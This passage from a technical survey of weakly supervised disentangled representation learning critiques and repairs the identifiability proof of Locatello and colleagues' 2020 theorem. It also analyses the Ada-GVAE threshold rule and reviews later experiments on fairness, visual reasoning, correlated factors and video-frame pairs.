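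Yet c does not separate the two blocks. The factors (0, 1, 0) give the coordinates (0, 1, 0), while (π/2, 1, 0) gives (π/2, 0, 1), so changing only the first factor changes all three coordinates. The shared coordinate does not depend on the changed factors, as step 3 requires, but the other two coordinates depend on the shared factor.

Locatello and colleagues argue that such a dependence would violate equation (8). But that equation only compares images with the same z_1, so it does not restrict what happens to the other coordinates when z_1 takes a different value. Shu and colleagues' rotating disc example depends on the same freedom. In their terms, the shared block is consistent but not restricted.

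### Why the theorem still holds

For step 4, it is enough that the coordinates in T depend only on the factors in S. This condition is weaker than the conclusion of step 3 and follows from equation (7). The argument below repairs the published proof. It assumes, as the published proof implicitly does, that the possible factor values form one connected region.

The first step is to show that each shared set has a single T. Suppose one T applied in one part of the region and a different T in another. Where the two parts met, more than d − k coordinates would have zero derivative with respect to the changed factors. Fewer than k coordinates could then vary with the k changed factors, which is impossible for a map with a smooth inverse.

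So if coordinate j is in T and factor i is not in S, the Jacobian entry ∂c_j/∂z_i is zero everywhere. The determinant of the Jacobian is a sum of products, each containing exactly one entry from each row and each column. Because the Jacobian is invertible, at least one of these products is nonzero. The entries in such a product match each coordinate with a different factor that it depends on. We can therefore renumber the coordinates so that coordinate i is matched with factor i.

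Any coordinate in T depends on its own factor, so that factor must be in S. T is therefore a subset of S, and since both sets have d − k members, T = S. If some shared set contains factor i but not factor j, coordinate i stays the same while factor j changes, so it does not depend on factor j. If such a set exists for every choice of i and j, each coordinate depends only on its own factor, which is equation (14).

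Thus, for any two factors in the data, each must sometimes change while the other stays the same. Theorem 1's assumption implies this condition, because if S and S′ have only factor i in common, both contain i, and any other factor j is missing from at least one of them. Pairs with one change also satisfy the condition if every factor sometimes changes.

Some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose the angles of two joints of the robot arm are independent Gaussians with equal variance, and in every pair either both joints move or neither does. An encoder that mixes the angles by rotating their plane 45 degrees still changes both of its coordinates when the joints move and neither when they stay still, so the pairs cannot be used to detect the mixing.

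This version of the argument covers more realistic data than the original theorem. It does not assume that the factors are independent. The new values can also depend on the old ones, as long as the changed factors can move a little in every direction and the candidate models allow for this, so small movements between video frames are acceptable. If sensor noise changes in every pair, only the coordinates assigned to noise may mix in other factors.

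### Related results in later papers

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) appears to contain the closest published discussion of the gap in step 3. Its theorem also concerns pairs with unknown changes, with at most one variable changed directly, and a lemma in its proof shows when the stronger conclusion of step 3 is correct.

In the lemma, a differentiable function f(a, b) takes a real number a and a vector b and returns a real number. If a has a fixed distribution and f(a, b) has the same distribution for every value of b, then f does not depend on b. To prove this, Brehmer and colleagues transform a and f(a, b) so that both are uniform between 0 and 1. The only differentiable functions that turn one uniform variable into another are a ↦ a and a ↦ 1 − a, and f cannot switch from one to the other as b changes smoothly.

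For a pair with k = 1, the lemma applies with f(a, b) as the changed coordinate, a as the changed factor and b as the shared factors. The coordinate must have the same distribution whatever the shared factors are, so by the lemma it does not depend on them. Step 3's conclusion is therefore correct for one real-valued change, although the proof uses the whole distribution of the pairs and not just equations (7) and (8). The lemma fails in two dimensions, because rotating a round Gaussian cloud by an angle that varies smoothly with b leaves its distribution unchanged. Brehmer and colleagues note that the lemma does not generalise to vectors, and give a counterexample to identifiability when the variables are angles on a circle.

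Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied pairs that always share the same block of factors. They proved only that a model can recover the shared block, which is the half of step 3 that the counterexample does not refute. They say the 2020 paper partly inspired the first step of their proof, but they call the technique in the second, main step "entirely novel". That step shows that the shared coordinates cannot depend on the factors that change.

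In his doctoral dissertation from the same year, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) again described the setting with unknown changes as "theoretically identifiable". The repaired argument supports this description.

### What the aggregate posterior leaves out

The wording of the theorem's conclusion is a separate problem, because it refers to the aggregate posterior. This distribution gives the frequency of each combination of learned coordinates, but not the factor values that produced it.

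For example, if size and hue are independent standard Gaussians, rotating them by 45 degrees leaves their distribution unchanged. The theorem's conclusion, taken literally, therefore holds for an encoder that outputs the rotated values, even though each coordinate mixes size and hue.

The theorem's conclusion, read literally, holds for every candidate, with or without pairs. A candidate that fits the data has an aggregate posterior equal to its own prior, and the assumptions require that prior to be a product of independent continuous distributions. Transforming each coordinate separately can turn any such product into any other, so the entangled models from the impossibility theorem satisfy the conclusion just as the true model does.

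The important result is equation (14), which describes the map from factors to coordinates and agrees with the single-coordinate version of the 2020 definition. Locatello and colleagues use the change-of-variables formula to derive the statement about the aggregate posterior from this equation, but the equation does not follow from that statement. Their discussion of the theorem does describe the stronger result, a one-to-one mapping between each true factor and a unique matching coordinate. The theorem would be more accurate with equation (14) in its conclusion.

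### A 2026 use with nothing changed

Researchers who cite the theorem need to check that their pairs meet its conditions. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) shows what can go wrong. In it, Chen, Li and colleagues trained networks to predict how physical systems evolve when some of the systems' properties are unknown. In one example, the systems are fluid flows that differ in viscosity. The training data record which simulated runs come from the same system, but not its viscosity.

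Their encoder reads part of one run and outputs a short latent vector. A second network takes this vector and the current state of a different run from the same system, and predicts what happens next. Because the two runs have different starting conditions, only information about the system itself helps the prediction. The researchers use the shortest latent vector that is sufficient.

In their supplement, Chen and colleagues apply the 2020 result to these pairs of runs. They describe the result as covering two observations that share K of d factors, and treat their own method as the case K = d because both runs come from a system with the same properties. They conclude that the latent coordinates are identifiable up to order and sign "without further structural assumptions".

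K = d means k = 0, so the shared set S always contains every factor. Two draws of S then always have all d factors in common, and the theorem's condition fails whenever d is at least 2. The weaker condition derived above also fails, because no factor ever changes while another stays the same. The pairs therefore give no basis for choosing one set of axes over another. If the encoder applied any smooth invertible mixing to its latent vector and the second network undid it, the predictions and the training error would stay the same.

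One could instead count the starting conditions, which do change between the runs, as factors. But every pair would then share the same factors, namely all the properties of the system. At best, this is the situation that von Kügelgen and colleagues studied, in which a model recovers the shared properties as a block but may mix them with one another. Even then, their theorem does not directly apply, because it does not cover the objective of predicting future states, which Chen and colleagues use to train their networks.

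Their measurements also show mixing. One of their systems is the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of nerve impulses, which has two unknown properties, a stimulus strength p and a recovery rate q. After training, the researchers fitted a quadratic formula that gives the two latent coordinates in terms of these properties:

c_1 = −0.08 − 3.76p + 0.75q + 12.75p² − 4.49pq − 0.75q²

c_2 = −0.22 + 2.01p + 0.57q − 1.53p² + 0.68pq − 0.78q²

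In the simulations, p ranges from 0.01 to 0.05 and q from 0.1 to 0.3. The table gives the changes the formula implies when one property moves across its whole range and the other stays in the middle of its range.

| | Change in c_1 | Change in c_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus strength rises from 0.01 to 0.05 | −0.16 | +0.08 |
| Recovery rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | +0.06 | +0.06 |

Each property clearly affects both coordinates, so the representation is entangled under the 2020 definition, but it still recovers the two properties as a block. The quadratic relationship predicted the results for systems outside the training set well (R² = 0.99), and Chen and colleagues describe the correspondence as smooth and approximately invertible. They are more cautious in the main text than in the supplement, writing that a formal theoretical account of these properties "remains open".

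Of their seven case studies, five have two unknown properties. In the other two, including the fluid flows, only viscosity varies, so any invertible coordinate is disentangled because there is no second property to mix with it. Prediction does not require disentanglement in any of the seven, because the second network can use a mixed latent vector just as well. Disentanglement matters if a scientist wants to read one coordinate as the stimulus and the other as the recovery rate. The training data would then need pairs of runs from different systems, with some pairs differing only in the stimulus and others only in the recovery rate. An experimenter who adjusts one control at a time would produce such pairs without needing to record the settings.

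## The adaptive algorithm and its experiments, 2020

Theorem 1 describes models that reproduce the distribution of the pairs exactly, but it doesn't show how to find one. Locatello and colleagues therefore modified the β-VAE to train on pairs of images. For each pair, their algorithm estimates which coordinates the two images share and forces those coordinates to agree by averaging them. Its two versions, the Adaptive Group VAE (Ada-GVAE) and the Adaptive Multi-Level VAE (Ada-ML-VAE), take their averaging formulas from Hosoya's Group VAE and Bouchacourt and colleagues' Multi-Level VAE, respectively. Unlike these older methods, the adaptive versions don't need to be told what each group of images shares.

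### One training step

For a pair of images x_1 and x_2, training goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes a Gaussian for every coordinate j of each image, with mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j for the first image and μ′_j and σ′_j for the second.
2. The algorithm computes the KL divergence δ_j between the two Gaussians for each coordinate.
3. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence, τ = ½(max δ_j + min δ_j).
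4. It treats each coordinate with δ_j < τ as shared, and replaces both of its Gaussians with a single average. The Ada-GVAE averages the means and the variances, and the Ada-ML-VAE multiplies the densities. The other coordinates keep their separate Gaussians.
5. The decoder rebuilds each image from a random draw from that image's Gaussians.
6. A gradient step adjusts the encoder and decoder to increase the objective.

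The objective, averaged over pairs, is

E_q̃(ẑ|x_1)[ log p_θ(x_1 | ẑ) ] + E_q̃(ẑ|x_2)[ log p_θ(x_2 | ẑ) ] − β · KL( q̃(ẑ | x_1) ‖ p(ẑ) ) − β · KL( q̃(ẑ | x_2) ‖ p(ẑ) ),

where q̃ is the encoder's distribution after the averaging in step 4. This is the β-VAE objective added up over two images, and the averaging is the only change. If k is known, the threshold is unnecessary, because the algorithm can simply average the d − k coordinates with the smallest divergences.

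Locatello and colleagues could instead have added a penalty for differences between shared coordinates. This would be a soft constraint, since small differences could remain if they improved the reconstruction. Averaging imposes a hard constraint by giving both images exactly the same distribution for each shared coordinate, so any difference between the images has to reach the decoder through the remaining coordinates. This also encourages the remaining coordinates to differ between the images, as equation (8) in the proof requires, although no term in the objective directly rewards such differences.

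### When the threshold gives the wrong answer

The divergence in step 2 has a closed form for Gaussians:

δ_j = log(σ′_j / σ_j) + (σ_j² + (μ_j − μ′_j)²) / (2σ′_j²) − ½.

If the two standard deviations are equal, the divergence is (μ_j − μ′_j)² / (2σ_j²), so it grows with the square of the difference between the means.

Suppose an encoder for the coloured squares is already disentangled and has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every coordinate. Between two images, the position changes a lot, the hue changes slightly and the size stays the same.

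| Coordinate | Mean for x_1 | Mean for x_2 | Divergence | Means after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| size | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| hue | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0 and 0 |
| position | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 and 0.5 |

The threshold is ½(2.0 + 0) = 1.0. The hue's divergence is below it, so the algorithm treats hue as shared and gives both squares the same intermediate hue, even though both hue and position changed. The decoder can then reproduce the difference in hue only if the position coordinate carries some information about hue, so training on this pair slightly favors an encoder that mixes the two factors.

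The example contradicts Locatello and colleagues' remark that the rule "always yields the correct k if the encoder is disentangled". The remark is true when only one factor changes, because the changed coordinate then has the only nonzero divergence. When more factors change, the rule is correct only if each changed coordinate has a divergence at least half as large as the largest one.

That condition often fails. Suppose two factors are uniformly distributed, the encoder represents both on the same scale with the same noise, and both get new values while another factor stays fixed. The rule then misses the smaller change whenever it is less than about 71% of the larger one, which happens in about 78% of pairs. Unequal noise also causes errors. If the encoder represents position with a standard deviation of 0.1 and hue with 0.5, the same change in the mean produces a divergence 25 times larger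 for position.

*Learning Group Importance using the Differentiable Hypergeometric Distribution* (2022) reports that a method with an adaptive rule estimated the same number of shared factors regardless of the true number. The estimate was often too high, which made the representation of the unshared factors worse.

Replacing a known k with the threshold also discards information that the identifiability argument uses. Suppose size and hue are independent standard Gaussians, each pair differs in one factor, and the encoder rotates size and hue by 45 degrees, with equal noise in both coordinates. When only the hue changes, both mixed coordinates change by the same amount, so both divergences are above the threshold and the algorithm averages neither coordinate. The decoder can undo the rotation, and the KL terms are unaffected because the prior and the noise are the same in every direction.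 The Ada-GVAE objective therefore has the same value for this entangled encoder as for a disentangled one. If the algorithm were given k = 1, it would have to average one of the two mixed coordinates, and the reconstructions would get worse.

Locatello and colleagues note that their objective recovers the factors when β = 1, given unlimited data and network capacity. This example shows that the guarantee does not extend to the threshold rule. However, the two coordinates' divergences tie only when the factors are mixed nearly evenly. With a rotation of 20 degrees, one coordinate's divergence is only 13% of the other's, so the algorithm averages that coordinate and the reconstruction gets worse. Real factors also seldom need equal precision, which may help an ordinary VAE find the right axes.

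### From the theorem to the training data

The threshold is one of several differences between the theorem and the experiments. Locatello and colleagues note that training only approximately matches the distribution of the pairs, that the number of pairs is finite, and that k may be unknown and vary from pair to pair. The discrete factors in their data sets are another difference. Locatello and colleagues say that the theorem's assumptions may not hold in practice but that its proof can guide the design of an algorithm. The experiments therefore test the algorithm, and a good result does not confirm the theorem.

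The researchers used the datasets dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and MPI3D, the set of robot-arm photographs. To make a pair, they drew a full set of factor values, chose either one factor or k factors, drew new values for those and looked up the two images. They tried values of k from 1 to d − 1, and also a random k for each pair. A new value could equal the old one, so k was an upper limit on the number of changes. Some pairs were therefore identical images, and even when k was large, some differed in a single factor, the case where the threshold rule works best.

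The learner received no labels, but the researchers had to know every factor to make the pairs. This applies to the robot photographs too, since they selected them from a complete catalogue of factor settings, not from neighbouring frames of a video. The pairs also lack the small, simultaneous changes found in real video, and the threshold misses small changes that accompany a large one.

In practice, the threshold is about half of the largest divergence, because the ten coordinates outnumber the factors in every data set and unused coordinates have divergences close to zero. The researchers trained 6,000 weakly supervised models with the two adaptive methods and the two original group methods, each with six values of β from 1 to 16 and ten seeds. They compared these with 9,000 unsupervised models trained with the six methods and the settings of the earlier study.

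### Disentanglement scores

The table shows the median DCI disentanglement score, in percent, when k was random. The first column gives the best of the six unsupervised methods on each data set.

| | Best unsupervised method | Ada-ML-VAE | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 30.4 (β-TCVAE) | 29.4 | 47.9 |
| SmallNORB | 32.7 (FactorVAE) | 34.1 | 33.8 |
| Cars3D | 27.8 (β-TCVAE) | 45.6 | 54.0 |
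| Shapes3D | 70.9 (β-TCVAE) | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| MPI3D | 28.7 (FactorVAE) | 28.5 | 40.1 |

The Ada-GVAE did better than every unsupervised method on all five data sets, though by only about one point on SmallNORB. The comparison favours the unsupervised methods in one way, because somebody without labels would not know which of the six to choose, but it also disadvantages them, because their medians include models trained with poor regularisation strengths. Locatello and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, using the true factors to select the best unsupervised models. The adaptive models, selected without labels, remained competitive.

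The medians do not quite match the paper's claims that both adaptive methods are consistently better than the unsupervised ones and that the Ada-GVAE is always at least as good as the Ada-ML-VAE. The Ada-ML-VAE was slightly behind the best unsupervised method on dSprites and MPI3D, and it beat the Ada-GVAE on all six scores computed for SmallNORB. The Ada-GVAE also compares less well with the unsupervised methods on some other scores. On MPI3D, for example, its median MIG was 28.4%, against 28.6% for FactorVAE.

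The typical adaptive model came close to being disentangled only on Shapes3D, where its median BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores were both 100% but its median MIG was only 56.2%. Three of the six factors in Shapes3D are hues, so some factors may have occupied more than one coordinate, which lowers the MIG. On the other data sets, DCI scores were between about 34% and 54%, which means that many coordinates still responded to several factors. Locatello and colleagues suggest that VAEs struggle with SmallNORB and MPI3D because the objects are too detailed or too small to reconstruct well.

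In most cases β = 1 worked best, whereas unsupervised β-VAEs usually need a much larger β. This may be because the pairs already push the model to separate the factors, so a larger β mainly removes information about the image. The researchers did not try values below 1, so the best value could be lower.

The adaptive methods also did best when k = 1 and got steadily worse as more factors changed. When many factors changed, the algorithm had little to average, and its results approached those of an ordinary β-VAE. On Shapes3D and MPI3D, the published theorem does not cover k = 1, though the weaker condition derived above does.

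### Exact and incomplete knowledge of the groups

When every pair differs in one factor (k = 1), an algorithm that is given this factor should do better than one that has to estimate it. As expected, the original Group VAE and Multi-Level VAE generally produced more disentangled representations in the experiments than their adaptive versions.

The researchers then let several factors change within a pair but gave the original methods a label for only one of them. Scores fell, most of all on dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, which have more factors. Averaging explains the drop. Suppose both hue and position change, but the label mentions only hue. The Group VAE then averages the position coordinate, so information about the change in position can reach the decoder only through the hue coordinate. Training on many such pairs pushes the encoder to put position into the coordinate meant for hue.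 An adaptive method can leave both coordinates unaveraged if both divergences are above the threshold.

Locatello and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches when someone knows part of what changed. Their adaptive methods performed roughly as well overall as Shu and colleagues' GANs, which did especially well on SmallNORB and MPI3D. When all but one factor could change, the adaptive methods did worse. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison because the two sets of experiments used different conditions.

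### Selecting runs by reconstruction loss

In the earlier study of unsupervised models, no quantity computable without labels reliably identified the well-disentangled runs. With pairs, the reconstruction loss identified them much better. This loss is the negative of the first two terms of the objective and measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the two images after the averaging. Across the adaptive models, a lower loss consistently went with higher disentanglement scores. The full objective was about as good for identifying well-disentangled models.

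The averaging probably explains why adaptive models learn more disentangled representations than ordinary VAEs. The impossibility theorem implies that an ordinary VAE can reconstruct an image equally well from an entangled code. In an adaptive model, an entangled encoder often spreads one changed factor unevenly over several coordinates. The algorithm averages the coordinates that changed less, so the decoder loses part of the information it needs to reconstruct the images.

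Some of the correlation may simply reflect differences in β. The models were trained with six values of β, and a high β makes reconstructions worse in any VAE. Since β = 1 also tended to give the best disentanglement, selecting for low reconstruction loss partly means selecting for β = 1. The correlation is still useful for choosing β without labels, but it is weaker evidence that the loss can identify the best of several seeds trained with the same β.

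### Predicting factors and shifted training data

Locatello and colleagues next tested whether the representations were useful for other tasks. Much of their evidence consists of rank correlations, which measure how closely the order of the models by one quantity, such as reconstruction loss, matches their order by another, such as accuracy on a task. A rank correlation can be high even if the best and worst models differ very little in accuracy. A low reconstruction loss also means that the representation contains more information about the image, which could help with a task whether or not the information is disentangled.

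The first task was to predict each factor's value from the representation. The researchers trained logistic regressions and boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, on 10 to 10,000 labelled examples. Ada-GVAE models with a lower reconstruction loss generally gave more accurate predictions. Adaptive models selected by this loss were also competitive with unsupervised models selected by their test accuracy.

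In the second task, the labelled training data differed systematically from the test data. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise shapes from red objects only, and then be tested on objects of every other colour. A rule based on a pure shape coordinate should still work on the other colours, but if the coordinate equals shape + hue, a cut-off learned from red objects will be wrong for blue ones.

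For each target factor, the researchers repeated the test ten times, each time choosing another factor at random and fixing its value in the training set. They used 10,000 labelled examples and only three data sets, because fixing the factor with the most values would have left 96 images of cars and 270 of SmallNORB's toys. Both the disentanglement scores and the reconstruction loss were correlated with accuracy on the shifted test data. Accuracy was lower than with an ordinary split between training and test data, but the two ranges overlapped considerably. Both were well above the accuracy of guessing only from how common each answer is.

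Locatello and colleagues call this compelling evidence that disentanglement helps a classifier to generalize. The test isolates the classifier's problem well, but it provides little information about how the encoder would handle unfamiliar images, because the encoder had trained on unlabelled pairs from the whole data set, which included objects of every colour.

### Fairness

The third task builds on a study of whether disentanglement makes predictions fairer. In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) considered a classifier that predicts a target factor when another factor is sensitive. Their standard of fairness is demographic parity, which requires the predictions to have the same distribution for every value of the sensitive factor. They assumed that the sensitive factor is independent of the target and unobserved during training.

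Even then, a classifier that uses the correct probabilities can be unfair. In their counterexample, the target y and the sensitive factor s are each 0 or 1, and the observation is x = min(y, s). Suppose both are fair coin tosses. If x = 1, then y must be 1. If x = 0, the probability that y = 1 is one third. A classifier that predicts 1 with these probabilities does so two thirds of the time when s = 1 but only one third of the time when s = 0, although y does not depend on s.

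This example depends on x = 0 leaving both factors uncertain. If every factor can be determined from the image, as Theorem 1 assumes, a perfect classifier always predicts y correctly, so it is fair whenever y and s are independent. Unfairness can then come only from the classifier's mistakes. Disentanglement might reduce unfairness by making the target easier to predict without also using the sensitive factor.

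The researchers measured unfairness as the average total variation distance between the overall distribution of predictions and the distribution for each value of s. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. In the coin example it is 1/6, or about 17%, for both values of s. They applied the measure to the 12,600 unsupervised models from the earlier study, with more than 90,000 classifiers, and treated each pair of factors in turn as target and sensitive factor. Unfairness reached 15% to 25% on five of the seven data sets.

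All the disentanglement scores except Modularity were correlated with lower unfairness on every data set, and DCI disentanglement had the strongest correlation. More disentangled models also gave more accurate predictions, which alone could explain the result. The researchers therefore compared each model with the five models closest to it in accuracy. The correlation became weaker but mostly remained. The main exception was SmallNORB, where it disappeared for four of the six scores, including DCI disentanglement. This is reasonable evidence that accuracy doesn't fully explain the correlation, although the correlations depend on which models the study included.

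In the 2019 study, choosing the representation that gave the most accurate classifier also led to a fairer classifier than random choice 84.2% of the time, but this method needs labels for the target. In the 2020 experiments, the Ada-GVAE's reconstruction loss was as strongly correlated with unfairness as the disentanglement scores were, and computing it requires no labels for the target or the sensitive factor. Ada-GVAE models trained with k = 1 and selected by this loss were fairer than the unsupervised models selected by accuracy. These experiments are still far from most real disputes about fairness, where the sensitive factor and the target are usually correlated.

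### Abstract visual reasoning

The fourth task uses puzzles like those in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common intelligence test. Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, created the puzzles from modified versions of dSprites and Shapes3D. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing, and the model has to choose the missing image from six options. Between one and three factors stay constant along each row. For instance, the objects in a row might all have the same colour and size, with different values in the next row. Each wrong answer breaks the pattern in at least one of these factors.

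A disentangled representation should make such puzzles easier, because a model can check whether three objects have the same colour by comparing only their colour coordinates. With the entangled map (size + hue, size − hue), the model first has to learn to combine two coordinates to recover the hue.

The researchers trained 360 unsupervised models and then ten reasoning networks on each representation, 3,600 in total. Early in training, representations with higher disentanglement scores led to more accurate answers, and disentanglement predicted accuracy much better than reconstruction error did. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores correlated most strongly with accuracy, followed by DCI disentanglement, while MIG and SAP correlated fairly weakly. The scores that did well mainly measure whether each coordinate encodes only one factor, so this property seems to matter more for this task than whether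 each factor is encoded in only one coordinate. That fits the 2020 definition, which allows groups of coordinates.

By the end of training, the correlation with disentanglement had largely disappeared, and reconstruction error had become the better predictor. A network with enough examples can evidently learn to use an entangled representation. The researchers counted the first 20,000 training steps as the few-sample period. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so "few" meant up to 640,000. They first measured accuracy after 1,000 steps, or 32,000 puzzles, so they did not test whether disentanglement helps a network that sees only a few hundred.

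The large unsupervised study had found no such benefit for predicting single factors. In his dissertation, Locatello concluded that no single structural property is likely to help with every task. He also wrote that the usefulness of disentanglement for controlling real robots was "still largely unproven".

In 2020, Locatello and colleagues repeated the reasoning experiment on Shapes3D with representations from the Ada-GVAE. Early in their training, the reasoning networks did clearly better with representations from models that had a lower reconstruction loss, so researchers could use the loss to choose useful representations for this task without labels. As in 2019, the advantage disappeared once the networks had seen enough puzzles.

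## Tests on correlated factors, video and unseen combinations, 2020 to 2026

In the 2020 experiments, every combination of factor values was equally common, and the researchers made each pair by drawing new values for factors they had chosen. Video recorded in an ordinary room has neither property. Later studies trained the same kinds of models on data that lacked one or both.

### Two correlated factors

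Träuble and colleagues trained 2,880 unsupervised models on versions of Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D in which one pair of factors was correlated. They used the six methods of the earlier large study. In one version of Shapes3D, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. The probability of a pair of factor values z_1 and z_2, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, was proportional to exp(−(z_1 − z_2)² / 2σ²), so a small σ kept the two values close together.

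Correlated factors should be hard for a VAE to disentangle because its prior has independent coordinates. If each factor depended on its own coordinate, the model would generate independent factors, and where size and angle are positively correlated in the data, it would draw too many small objects at large angles. Träuble and colleagues proved that a model with such a prior can match correlated data exactly only if it is entangled. For instance, suppose size s and angle a are jointly Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation ρ. Then s + a and s − a have variances 2(1 + ρ) and 2(1 − ρ) and covariance zero, so after rescaling they match the prior. Entangled models therefore fit correlated data better than a disentangled one, whereas in the impossibility theorem they fit equally well.

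The trained models behaved much like this example. Under strong correlation, changing one coordinate typically moved size and angle together, and changing another moved them in opposite directions. To measure this mixing, the researchers calculated how important each coordinate was for predicting each factor, and linked the two when that importance exceeded a threshold. The entanglement score of two factors is the highest threshold at which shared coordinates still connect them. Each score below is an average over 180 models.

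| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the arm's two movements | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and small on the other two data sets, where the models mixed these factors somewhat even without correlation.

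The usual disentanglement scores, computed over all factors, showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation, because one badly mixed pair has little effect on an average. The mixing did show up in the DCI disentanglement score when the researchers computed it for only the two correlated factors.

This makes some newer results hard to interpret. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) tests a training objective that rewards factors whose recombinations are valid. The method's DCI score on Shapes3D was 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs of factors. The drop is smaller than the variation between the three seeds, but the scores cover all the factors, so a correlated pair could still be mixed.

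### Correcting the mixture

A few labels can remove much of the entanglement after training. Träuble and colleagues found the two coordinates that encoded size and angle, fitted a linear regression from them to the true values, and replaced the coordinates with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score at σ = 0.2 fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000, it fell only slightly further, to 0.15.

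The repair requires two coordinates that contain the correlated factors and little else. Linear regression also needs factors with a natural order, which object colour lacks, so for colour the researchers used a small neural network and 1,000 labels from images with independent factors. This reduced the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and viewing angle.

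Training on pairs worked better and needed no labels. The researchers trained 360 Ada-GVAE models on three correlated versions of Shapes3D, with pairs that differed in one factor. If that factor was one of the correlated two, they drew its new value from those likely given the other factor, so the pairs never broke the correlation and the change was usually small. At every correlation strength, many of the models still had perfect DCI scores. Another 1,020 models, trained on pairs that could break the correlation, gave similar results.

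The Ada-GVAE has the same independent prior as the unsupervised models, so the pairs evidently outweighed its bias towards entanglement. This agrees with the repaired identifiability argument, which doesn't require independent factors. But the conditions were otherwise favourable, because Shapes3D was already the Ada-GVAE's best data set and a single change per pair is the easiest case for its threshold rule.

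Correlation also made the unsupervised representations less fair when a classifier predicted one correlated factor and the other was sensitive. Using pairs reduced this unfairness, sometimes to zero. But Träuble and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to intervene on a person's sex or race, so suitable pairs may not exist where fairness matters most.

### Neighbouring video frames

Video provides pairs of frames without anyone choosing what changes between them. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020), Klindt, Schott and colleagues measured how much an object's horizontal position, vertical position and area changed between nearby frames, using more than 300,000 transitions of object outlines from YouTube and driving videos.

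Most changes were small and a few were large. The researchers fitted a generalised Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−λ|change|^α), and found that α ≈ 0.5 fitted best. A Gaussian has α = 2, and a smaller α means a sharper peak at zero and more frequent large jumps. So a factor in natural video usually changes very little, whereas the shared factors in the 2020 model do not change at all. The changes also depend on one another, because an object's motion often affects both its position and its apparent size.

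This pattern can identify the right axes. Suppose size changes by 2 between two frames and hue does not change. In a disentangled representation, the absolute changes add up to 2. If an encoder rotates the two factors by 45 degrees, each coordinate changes by 1.41 and the total is 2.83, which is less probable under a Laplace distribution (α = 1). Under a Gaussian, the probability depends on the sum of squares, which is 4 in both cases, so the rotation goes undetected.

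Klindt and colleagues proved a general version for independent Gaussian factors that change independently of one another. If α is below 2, any model that uses the correct α and λ and reproduces the distribution of frame pairs recovers the factors up to order and sign. This doesn't require knowing how many factors changed. The result is stronger than the 2020 theorem, which leaves the scale of each factor open, but the proof assumes a specific distribution of changes.

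Their model, SlowVAE, treats the first frame as an ordinary VAE does. For the second frame, it replaces the fixed prior with a Laplace distribution centred on the first frame's code, so the KL term penalizes changes between the frames. Unlike the Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE doesn't estimate which coordinates changed, so it needs no threshold.

The table compares the two methods' scores in percent, averaged over ten seeds. DCI requires discrete factors, so for continuous ones the researchers used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), computed by matching each factor with a coordinate and averaging the correlations.

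| Training pairs | Score | Ada-GVAE | SlowVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, changed as in 2020 | DCI | 32.3 | 47.7 |
| dSprites, Laplace-distributed changes | DCI | 39.0 | 65.4 |
| Sprites with movements from YouTube, discrete | DCI | 21.8 | 18.9 |
| Sprites with movements from YouTube, continuous | MCC | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Pedestrian outlines, 0.05 seconds apart | MCC | 62.6 | 66.1 |
| Pedestrian outlines, 0.15 seconds apart | MCC | 67.6 | 79.6 |

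SlowVAE's lead in the first row is doubtful, because Locatello and colleagues had reported a median of 47.9% for the Ada-GVAE, equal to SlowVAE's, on dSprites pairs made in much the same way. Neither method was clearly better on the sprites with natural movements.

SlowVAE did have a clear advantage on pairs of pedestrian outlines taken 0.15 seconds apart. In the best SlowVAE model, no coordinate had a correlation above 10% with a factor other than its own, compared with 27% in the best Ada-GVAE model. The outlines came from real driving videos, so their shapes and movement are natural, but they are plain silhouettes without colour, lighting or background. Only three factors were measured: horizontal position, vertical position and size.

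*Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) returns to artificial pairs made by the 2020 procedure, but uses realistically rendered images of a teapot with ten factors. The Ada-GVAE achieved decent DCI disentanglement, but a linear formula could not predict the factors from its representation. Standard self-supervised methods, which train an encoder without a decoder, recovered the factors well but mixed them more. Decent disentanglement is compatible with poor linear prediction because a representation can separate the factors it encodes while losing others or distorting their scales.

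### A robot finger and a cube

In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) tested whether training on pairs works for detailed images. They rendered a million images of a robot finger next to a coloured cube. Seven factors determine each image: the finger's three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and hue. The finger can hide part of the cube but can't pass through it or the floor, so some combinations are impossible. The images cover about 0.065% of all combinations.

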